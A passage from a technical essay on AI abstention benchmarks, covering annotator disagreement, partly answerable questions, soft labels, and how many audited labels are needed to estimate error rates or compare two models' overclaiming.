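| Nie and colleagues | Accuracy | About 0.9 | About 0.5 |
| Nakamura and colleagues, seven more reliable tasks | Agreement with one person | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| Nakamura and colleagues, seven less reliable tasks | Agreement with one person | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Combat care dataset | Accuracy | 0.79 | 0.65 |

The combat care comparison rests on 88 items, and its difference of 0.14 could be anything from 0 to 0.28. The other declines are clear, but they arise partly because the questions are harder and partly because the scoring is arbitrary. When annotators are split almost evenly, a model with a defensible answer has little better than an even chance of matching the label.

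The models also differed from one another mostly where people did. On Nakamura and colleagues' more reliable tasks, two randomly drawn model verdicts differed about 8% of the time when the three people were unanimous and 25% of the time when they were split. Dropping the split questions would therefore remove much of the difference between models. Some of that difference reflects skill, and some reflects only different readings of the instructions. When the researchers clarified the instructions for one task, agreement among the people rose from 0.27 to 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so the wording had caused much of the disagreement.

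In Natural Questions, the unanimous "unanswerable" group contains many questions that a model can reject without reading the page. Asai and Choi found that 38% of their sample were ill-formed or too vague to answer, such as "the judds love can build a bridge album". A classifier that saw only the question correctly marked over 90% of these as unanswerable. A model may therefore achieve high recall in this group by spotting malformed queries, although the benchmark is meant to test whether it notices that information is missing.

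The disputed items may also be important. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) collected possible factual errors in medical text that at least one human or automatic checker had missed. In the first round of review, 35% of the medical experts' judgements identified a major error.

If removing the disputed questions changes a result, it helps to find out whether better labels or a different set of questions caused the change. Kochergin and Konovalov did this for their search systems. Replacing the shortcut's labels with labels based on reading the documents raised Qwen3-4B's AUROC by 0.10 to 0.19, but the new labels also excluded some contexts and restored others. On the contexts that both sets of labels kept, the gain was still 0.08 to 0.16, so most of it came from the change in labels.

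These objections rule out using the unanimous score as a cleaner substitute for the overall one. They do not count against printing both.

### A category for partly answerable questions

Annotators sometimes disagree because neither "answerable" nor "unanswerable" describes the question well. *Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (2019) examined 100 questions that legal experts had answered from an app's privacy policy, and found that the experts disagreed on 26. One user asked who is allowed to use the app. Most experts found no answer, but others pointed to a sentence that excludes children under 13. In 11 of the 26, the experts had understood the question differently.

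A "partly answerable" category would suit the app question, but not a question that two people interpret differently. Such a category may be needed often. *Compression-Aware Abstention* (2026) labelled contexts as sufficient or insufficient using a text-matching rule, then asked GPT-5 to judge 400 of them with "partial" as a third option. GPT-5 chose "partial" for 12% of them. The conversational benchmark *MTRAG* (2025) had a partly answerable class from the start.

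Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Answerability of Queries in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, built RaCGEval, a programming benchmark with three categories. Each item pairs a request for code with descriptions of three functions from a software library. The request is answerable if the functions cover all of it, partly answerable if they cover only some of it, and unanswerable if they cover none of it. The researchers made the harder items from answerable ones, for instance by replacing the needed functions or by adding a second request that the supplied functions did not cover.

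A swapped-in function sometimes turned out to do the task, so four programming experts then labelled every item separately and discussed any items they disagreed on. They ended up with 283 answerable, 241 partly answerable and 492 unanswerable items. Two more experts labelled the benchmark without seeing these labels, and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two sets of labels, was 0.74.

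That is good agreement for a three-way choice, but a single figure for all 1,016 items doesn't show whether the experts disagreed mainly about the partly answerable ones, though that seems likely. The four original votes per item would show this, and would also make it possible to report scores separately by level of agreement.

The best model that Kim and colleagues tested, a small fine-tuned one, chose the right category 46.7% of the time, less than the 48.4% it would have scored by always choosing "unanswerable". They tested only GPT-3.5 and models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

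In a further experiment, the researchers let a model write code only for requests classified as answerable, so it refused partly answerable ones. Reducing any benchmark's three categories to two requires a choice like this, which can determine which model scores higher. Suppose models K and L both abstain on 90% of RaCGEval's unanswerable items and 5% of its answerable ones, but K abstains on half of the partly answerable items and L on a tenth.

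| Treatment of partly answerable items | K: recall | K: over-abstention | K: gap | L: recall | L: over-abstention | L: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model should abstain | 76.8% | 5.0% | 71.8 points | 63.7% | 5.0% | 58.7 points |
| Model should answer | 90.0% | 25.7% | 64.3 points | 90.0% | 7.3% | 82.7 points |
| Left out | 90.0% | 5.0% | 85.0 points | 90.0% | 5.0% | 85.0 points |

K leads by 13 points under one convention and trails by 18 under the other, although the models behave identically on every clear-cut item. The most informative report would give the rates for clear-cut items and, separately, each model's abstention rate on the partly answerable ones (50% and 10%). Better still, the scoring could have a category for partial replies, in which the model answers what it can and names what is missing. Kirichenko and colleagues' yes/no judge cannot make that distinction.

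### Scoring against the share of annotators

A benchmark can also keep the votes instead of reducing them to one label. If three of five annotators consider a question unanswerable, it counts as 0.6 of an unanswerable question and 0.4 of an answerable one. These fractional labels are called soft labels. With w for the share of annotators who would abstain and A equal to 1 if the model abstains:

soft abstention recall = sum of w·A / sum of w

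soft over-abstention rate = sum of (1 − w)·A / sum of (1 − w)

For the first example in this section, G's soft rates are 82.2% and 13.0%, and H's are 83.0% and 12.8%. The gap between the two rates is now 1.0 point larger for H than for G, down from 4.6 points, because H's good results on disputed questions count for less.

Soft labels make sense when the annotators' disagreement is legitimate. If the dissenting annotator simply missed the answer, soft labels bring back an error that the majority vote had removed. Soft labels also lower the maximum gap a model can achieve. A model that sided with the majority on every question in that example would have a soft gap of only 84 points.

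Choosing between soft labels and a majority vote often makes no difference when annotators rarely disagree. *STABLEVAL* (2026) compares the two on a dataset of abusive messages to chatbots, where annotators were unanimous on 78.4% of items, and finds that both rank the systems in the same order. This was an easy test because there were only two systems to rank.

If a model gives probabilities, researchers can compare them with the share of annotators who chose each answer. Nie and colleagues did this and found that closeness to the human votes bore little relation to accuracy. By Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of distance, DistilBERT came closest to the human votes on two of their three datasets, but it was the least accurate of the nine models on both. On one of those datasets, giving every option the same probability would have beaten all nine models. Such a score can reward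 vague predictions, so it should be reported alongside the ordinary rates. It also needs many votes per question, since a 3–2 vote is compatible with a true share for the majority answer anywhere from about 23% to 88%.

Neither method can distinguish a confident vote from the vote of an annotator who thought that answering and abstaining were both defensible but had to pick one, because the label records only the choice. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) shows that when more than one rating is defensible, the way researchers collect and combine ratings affects which automatic judge appears best.

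### Setting the uncertain questions aside

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated the questions they could not settle from the rest. They checked all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, using outside specialists, repeated attempts by several leading models, and a final decision by their own experts. They confirmed 668 questions without changes, corrected and rechecked 1,143, and marked 689 as uncertain. Each uncertain question has a note on the source of the doubt and the kind of expertise that might resolve it.

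The corrections raised the accuracy of all seven models in the main results by 8 to 12 points on the full set, but did not change their ranking. On the questions with a corrected problem or answer, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points, and GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first. Human experts made the final decisions, but models helped check the questions and propose corrections, which may have favoured some of the models tested.

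Zhai and colleagues attempted corrections only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where they could verify an answer reliably, so flawed questions in engineering and the humanities mostly ended up in the uncertain group. Leaving that group out would give the sciences more weight in the test. The paper gives no separate scores for the group, so readers can't tell whether the models compare differently on those questions.

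Nakamura and colleagues suggest including such items without choosing a label. They calculate the result twice, counting every ambiguous item first as a "no" and then as a "yes", and report the range. The width of the range equals the share of items that are ambiguous. On HLE-Verified, the range for one model's accuracy would be about 28 points wide, more than the 19-point gap between the best and worst of the seven models. The method is therefore most useful when few items are ambiguous.

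### What to state beside the scores

A reader needs to know how many labels each question received, because unanimity is a weaker condition with two annotators than with five. The reader also needs to know how many questions had unanimous labels and how many did not. An overall kappa can't replace these counts, because it also depends on how common each label is.

The report should also give the rule for turning votes into labels, including how ties are handled. Natural Questions counts a question as answerable if at least two of its five annotators found an answer, so a 3–2 vote for "no answer" still produces the label "answerable". Ties can occur whenever the number of annotators is even or there are more than two options. In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), a study of translated benchmarks, 23 of 500 items had no majority, and 13 of those came from one of the five languages. The main comparison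 excludes all 23, but the paper also gives a lower bound that counts every tie as an error. *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024) reports accuracy on a medical exam after removing flawed questions by majority vote and by unanimous vote, and gives the number of questions left in each case.

Finally, the report should say whether the researchers fixed the groups before they ran any models. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) describes a review in which people relabelled only the examples where two models and the existing label did not all agree. The models' accuracy rose by 2 to 9 points, but nobody looked for errors that the models and the original annotators shared. If researchers form the groups from the annotators' votes alone, before any model has answered, the models under test cannot influence which questions count as clear.

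## How many carefully checked labels does a reliable comparison need?

The number of carefully checked labels needed depends on what they are for. Estimating how often a benchmark's labels are wrong can take well over a thousand, and correcting one model's over-abstention rate usually takes several hundred. Finding out which of two models overclaims less can take about a hundred, if the auditors check the questions on which the models differ.

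### Estimating how many labels are wrong

To estimate a label's predictive value v to within a margin E, with 95% confidence, auditors need a random sample of about

n = 1.96² · v(1 − v) / E²

If v_A is near 0.95, estimating it to within 2 points requires checking about 456 questions labelled answerable (3.84 × 0.0475 / 0.0004). Halving the margin to 1 point quadruples the number to 1,825. If v_U is near 0.90, estimating it to within 2 points requires checking 864 questions labelled unanswerable.

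These figures assume a benchmark much larger than the sample. If only 500 questions carry the label, we can divide n by 1 + (n − 1)/500, which reduces 456 to 239. Checking 239 labels is enough to estimate the error rate among those 500, but not to predict how often the same annotators would mislabel new questions.

To estimate a label's predictive value, auditors can sample from the questions with that label, so every question they check counts. Estimating the label's sensitivity takes more checking, because only truly unanswerable questions count and nobody knows in advance which those are. Medical researchers allow for this by dividing the number of patients they need with the disease by its prevalence. In an example from *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance*, estimating a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points takes about 138 patients with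 a fracture, which means recruiting 692 patients if 20% of them have one.

When error rates differ between parts of a benchmark, a stratified audit can estimate the overall error rate with fewer checked labels. Suppose half of a benchmark's labels have an error rate of 1% and the other half 20%. Estimating the overall rate to within 2 percentage points takes about 900 checked labels with a simple random sample. Drawing four of every five labels from the worse half, and weighting the results to correct for this, reduces the number to about 600. The share of suspect labels ranges from 0.9% to 32.6% across AbstentionBench's subsets, so stratifying may give a similar reduction there.

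### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

Auditors rarely know the error rate in advance, so they may want to keep checking labels until the confidence interval is narrow enough. Ordinary intervals are not valid when auditors choose the stopping point this way. If the first 20 labels happen to be right, for example, the usual formula gives an interval of zero width and the audit stops immediately. Lin and colleagues use confidence sequences, which are intervals designed to hold at every sample size simultaneously, so auditors can stop at any point without invalidating them.

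Their method also estimates the error rate in each group of records as the audit proceeds, and reads more from groups that are large and uncertain. They tested it by replaying audits of four datasets that already had corrected labels. The table gives the median number of checks needed to estimate the error rate to within 2 points at 95.5% confidence:

| Dataset | Sequential, directed | Sequential, random order | Fixed size, ordinary interval |
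|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan wildlife records | 603 | 814 | 1,481 |
| CIFAR-10N (small photos) | 790 | 980 | 1,434 |
| ReImageNet (photos) | 1,394 | 1,539 | 748 |
| CleanCoNLL (names in text) | 281 | 293 | 119 |

The comparison slightly favors the last column, which relies on an approximation and on the true variance, which real auditors would not know. Even so, the option to stop early roughly doubled the number of checks needed on ReImageNet. The middle half of the ReImageNet runs ranged from 1,161 to 1,700 checks, so a team would need to be flexible about how many checks it does. On the wildlife records, the sequential method needed less than half as many checks as the fixed-size audit. Errors there cluster by camera station, which makes them easier to predict. Lin and colleagues note that directing the audit saves little when all groups are about equally uncertain.

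Directing the audit helped more with complicated scores. For five such scores, including F1 on two of the datasets, a directed audit took 36% to 71% fewer checks than one in random order.

### Correcting one model's rates

An error in the estimate of v_U or v_A carries over into any rate corrected by inversion. If the label errors are random, the standard errors that the audit adds are approximately:

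for a_A: [v_U·(a_U − a_A) / (v_U + v_A − 1)] · √(v_A(1 − v_A) / n_A)

for a_U: [v_A·(a_U − a_A) / (v_U + v_A − 1)] · √(v_U(1 − v_U) / n_U)

n_A and n_U are the numbers of audited questions labeled "answerable" and "unanswerable". For the careful model in the running example, the first bracket is 0.90 × 0.86 / 0.85 = 0.91. With 100 audited "answerable" labels, the square root is 0.022, so the audit adds a standard error of 2.0 points to the estimate of an over-abstention rate whose true value is 4%. With 1,000 labels, it adds 0.6 points.

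| | True value | Added error, 100 of each label | 400 of each | 1,000 of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful model: recall | 90% | 2.9 points | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Careful model: over-abstention | 4% | 2.0 points | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Careful model: gap | 86 points | 3.8 points | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Overconfident model: recall | 40% | 1.3 points | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Overconfident model: over-abstention | 2% | 0.9 points | 0.4 | 0.3 |
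| Overconfident model: gap | 38 points | 1.7 points | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The added error is proportional to the model's discrimination gap, so better models need larger audits to reach the same precision. The careful model needs about five times as many audited labels as the overconfident one.

If the benchmark's questions are a sample from a wider population, a rate measured on 1,000 questions also has sampling error, which is about 0.9 points for the careful model's over-abstention. Combining this with the 0.6 points of error from an audit of 1,000 labels gives a total of 1.1 points. A larger audit would barely reduce that total, because it would leave the sampling error unchanged.

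Checking the questions the model abstains on first is more efficient than a purely random audit. Among 1,000 questions labelled answerable, the careful model abstains on about 83, and 45 of those are mislabelled. A random audit of 100 questions would include only about eight of the 83. Checking all 83 removes most of the uncertainty, and small random samples from the other combinations of label and response can provide the remaining data for the four-group calculation described earlier. However, each new model abstains on different questions, so auditors must check some additional questions for each one.

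Lee and colleagues did similar planning for scores from a judge model. In their example, the judge accepts 90% of correct responses and rejects 70% of incorrect ones, the number of judged responses is unlimited, and the raw score is 30%. They report that about 200 human-checked examples make the 95% interval shorter than 0.1.

This case is unusually easy because the raw score is 30%, which is what the judge would give a model that was always wrong. The corrected score is therefore zero, and the formula cuts off the half of the interval below zero. Even then, the formula gives a length of 0.13 with 100 correct and 100 incorrect responses, and just under 0.1 with 200 of each, so the 200 is probably a count for each kind. At a raw score of 50% (a true score of 33%), the variance formula implies that an interval of length 0.1 requires about 880 examples in total.

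Lee and colleagues also show how to divide the examples between the two kinds. They check a pilot sample of about ten of each to estimate the judge's error rates, then collect more of the kind that contributes more uncertainty. At a raw score of 50%, the best split is 1.7 incorrect responses for every correct one, which lowers the total from 880 to about 745. The same reasoning applies to an audit of answerability labels. The best split for correcting the careful model's gap is about four "unanswerable" labels for every three "answerable" ones. For correcting its over-abstention rate alone, nearly all the readings should go to "answerable" labels.

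### Deciding which of two models is ahead

Suppose two models answer the same truly unanswerable questions. They behave differently on a share d of them, meaning that one abstains and the other answers, and their true overclaiming rates differ by δ. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a sample-size formula for paired comparisons. For yes/no outcomes, with a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, it becomes:

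n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (d − δ²) / δ²

With d = 15% and δ = 5 points, this gives about 463 questions.

| Models behave differently on | True difference 5 points | 3 points | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of questions | 306 | 864 | 1,954 |
| 15% | 463 | 1,300 | 2,935 |
| 25% | 777 | 2,172 | 4,898 |

The number of questions needed depends heavily on how often the two models disagree. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives the range for this rate, from the difference between the two recalls to the rate that two independent tests would produce. For models with recalls of 90% and 85%, the range is 5% to 22%, which corresponds to 149 to 683 questions. Researchers can narrow it before anyone checks a label by running both models and counting how often they behave differently on the questions labelled unanswerable.

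The formula counts unanswerable questions only. If they make up a tenth of the benchmark, 463 of them require a benchmark of about 4,630.

It also assumes that the questions are independent, which SQuAD's are not, because several share each paragraph. Miller found that the correct standard error was 1.1 times the naive one on RACE-H, 1.9 times on MGSM and 3.05 times on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage. When the standard error triples, a test needs nine times as many questions for the same precision.

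Comparing many models also raises the number of labels needed. Ten models make 45 pairs, and a simple correction that keeps the chance of any false positive at 5% raises the requirement from 463 labels to about 990. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for planning and analysing such comparisons, applies a somewhat more powerful correction and can estimate the required number by simulation when both models tend to do badly on the same questions.

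Running each model several times per question can reduce the number of labels needed if the model's answers vary between runs. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, averaging ten answers per question instead of using one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points without requiring extra labels.

These numbers assume correct labels. Uncorrected random errors shrink the difference between two discrimination gaps by the attenuation factor but leave the noise about the same. The number of questions needed therefore grows roughly as one over the factor squared. A factor of 0.85 requires 1.4 times as many questions, and 0.67 requires 2.2 times as many. A factor of 0.05, the rough value for the strongest search system that Kochergin and Konovalov tested, would require 400 times as many. Inversion doesn't reduce the number of questions needed, because it rescales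 the difference and the noise together.

### Reading the questions on which the models differ

If both models abstain on a question, or both answer it, the question adds equally to their overclaiming counts, whether or not it is answerable. The difference between their counts therefore comes only from questions that one model answers and the other abstains on, so auditors should check those first.

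Models E and F from earlier show how much this can save. F missed the same buried answers as the annotators, so it scored higher than E even though E was better. Suppose the two behave differently on 117 of the 1,000 questions:

| | Only E abstains | Only F abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled unanswerable, truly unanswerable | 36 | 18 |
| Labelled unanswerable, truly answerable | 0 | 43 |
| Labelled answerable, truly answerable | 10 | 10 |

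According to the labels, F avoids 61 overclaims that E makes, and E avoids 36 that F makes. Reading the 117 questions reduces F's count to 18 and leaves E's at 36, so E overclaims less. By McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes/no results, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.4% of the time if the models overclaimed equally often. The same readings show that F over-abstains more, by 53 questions to 10. E is better on both rates, so its discrimination gap must also be larger. These conclusions require no assumption about what caused the label errors.

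The auditors have to include disagreements on questions labelled answerable, since some of those questions may be unanswerable. If there are too many disagreements to read, a random sample will do.

These readings show that E makes 18 fewer overclaims than F, but turning that difference into a rate requires the number of truly unanswerable questions, including those on which the models agree. Here the count is nearly right after the 43 corrections (457 instead of 450), but on the strongest search system in Kochergin and Konovalov's study, about nine in ten "insufficient" labels were wrong. Each model's own overclaiming rate is also unknown, because nobody has checked the questions that both answered. Checking a random sample of the other 883 questions would make it possible to estimate both the number of unanswerable questions and each model's rate.

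Medical researchers have the same problem when only patients with a positive test get a biopsy. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* describes a hypothetical study of 82 patients who had two scans for lung cancer. The 21 who were negative on both had no biopsy, so the number of patients with cancer is unknown and nobody can calculate either scan's true-positive rate.

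The ratio of two true-positive rates can still be estimated, because both rates are divided by the same unknown total, which cancels. *Screening for Cervical Cancer Precursors With p16/Ki-67 Dual-Stained Cytology* reports a study that checked only patients who were positive on at least one of three tests, and compared the tests by the ratio of their true-positive rates. The researchers could also estimate each rate, because disease was almost absent among patients negative on all three. It would be unsafe to assume that almost every unanswerable question leads at least one model to abstain, since two overconfident models often answer the same unanswerable question.

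When many models are compared, at least two of them disagree on a large share of the questions, so auditors have to choose which of those questions to check. Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, use the pattern of agreement between models to pick the items that best separate the leading candidates. In tests on 26 tasks, this reduced the labelling needed to find the best model by more than 70% compared with the previous best method. The method could pick the wrong model when most of the models make the same mistake, so the answerability audit should still include some randomly chosen questions.

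### When disagreements are not enough

The shortcut works for metrics based on a single decision to answer or abstain. Some benchmarks instead score a model's confidence across every abstention threshold. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (Kuboyama, 2026) studies one such score, AUGRC, which penalises wrong answers more when the model was more confident in them.

Choosing between two models can require labels even when they give the same answers. For example, model A might be more confident than model B in the first of two answers and less confident in the second. If only one answer is wrong, the model with less confidence in it has the better score, so the choice depends on which answer the labels mark as wrong.

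Kuboyama compared small sets of classifiers on nine datasets, in 108 combinations. The classifiers disagreed on about 21% of the items on average. Labelling only those items was enough to identify the most accurate classifier in all 108 cases, but never enough to identify the one with the best AUGRC. In 96 cases, Kuboyama could prove from the predictions and confidence rankings alone that labelling 20% of the items would not be enough. The smallest set of labels that settled the choice averaged 56% to 57% of the items, and finding that set requires knowing all the labels. Without that knowledge, labelling items in a simple order settled only 30 of the 108 choices by the time 80% of the items were labelled. Accepting any classifier within 0.005 of the best score raised this to 76.

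These numbers are high partly because Kuboyama required that no possible labelling of the unread items could change the winner. A statistical test that accepts 95% confidence can stop much sooner. The labels also recorded the correct class, not answerability. Still, the results suggest that auditing only disagreements is risky when a benchmark ranks models by AUROC or another measure of confidence.

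### One label on many questions, or several on a few?

A team with money for 3,000 ordinary annotations could label 3,000 questions once, or label 1,000 questions three times and take the majority vote. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proves that labeling each question once is better for finding the more accurate of two yes/no classifiers, if the budget is large enough.

Label errors attenuate differences in accuracy. If each label is right with probability q, a true accuracy difference of ε appears as (2q − 1)ε on average. With q = 0.8, a single label preserves 60% of the difference and a majority of three preserves 79%, which is 1.32 times as much. But using the same number of labels to cover three times as many questions improves the ratio of signal to noise by √3, or 1.73. Three votes per question improve it by a factor of 1 + 2q(1 − q), which is never more than 1.5, so labeling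 more questions is always better. With q = 0.95, the three votes improve the signal by less than 10%.

This argument is only a sketch, because it compares bounds on the probability of error. The full proof covers large budgets. For smaller ones, Dorner and Hardt calculated exact probabilities for nearly five billion combinations of settings and found no exceptions. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) supports the result with real ratings. Rating n documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice.

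The theorem has several conditions:

- Labels are independent, and each is more likely right than wrong. The correct label is by definition the one that most of the whole annotator population would choose.
- Labels are at least as accurate on the items that only the better classifier gets right as on those that only the worse one gets right.
- Differences in difficulty between items do not weaken majority votes much more on the second group of items than on the first.
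- Additional unlabelled items cost little.

E and F violate the second condition badly. E alone behaves correctly on 89 questions, but the label is right on only 46 of them (52%). F alone behaves correctly on 28, and all 28 labels are right. Measured against these labels, E's accuracy is 2.5 points below F's, although its true accuracy is 6.1 points higher. More questions of the same kind would only make the wrong result look more certain. Dorner and Hardt acknowledge that several labels per item can help in such cases. They help if a single annotator sometimes misses a buried answer but most annotators would find it. If most would miss it, the majority vote is wrong more often than a single label, and only a more careful reading can fix the label.

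Dorner and Hardt point out that the theorem also doesn't apply to estimating a rate. With the same label error rates, the careful model's over-abstention rate would still be measured as 8.3% instead of 4% on a million questions, because extra questions reduce chance variation but not bias. A result about accuracy doesn't automatically carry over to recall or over-abstention either, because random label errors can reverse the order of models on those metrics.

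The best balance between questions and labels can differ for graded, subjective ratings. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, simulated ratings of toxic and offensive text, where the spread of opinion is the target. When the metric was the average distance from the mean human rating, adding ratings per item helped more than adding items, and 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters each. More items were better when the metric counted the items on which one model came closer. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports that the best number of raters per item rises further when the simulation includes each rater's habits, from 40 to 100 on one dataset. These results are relevant to soft answerability labels, which also treat the division of opinion as the target.

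An audit sample needs careful labels, even if that means fewer of them, because every correction assumes they are correct. An audit of 864 "unanswerable" labels has a margin of error of about 2 points, but its estimate could be off by 4 points if it relied only on a first reading like that of Tran and colleagues' experts.
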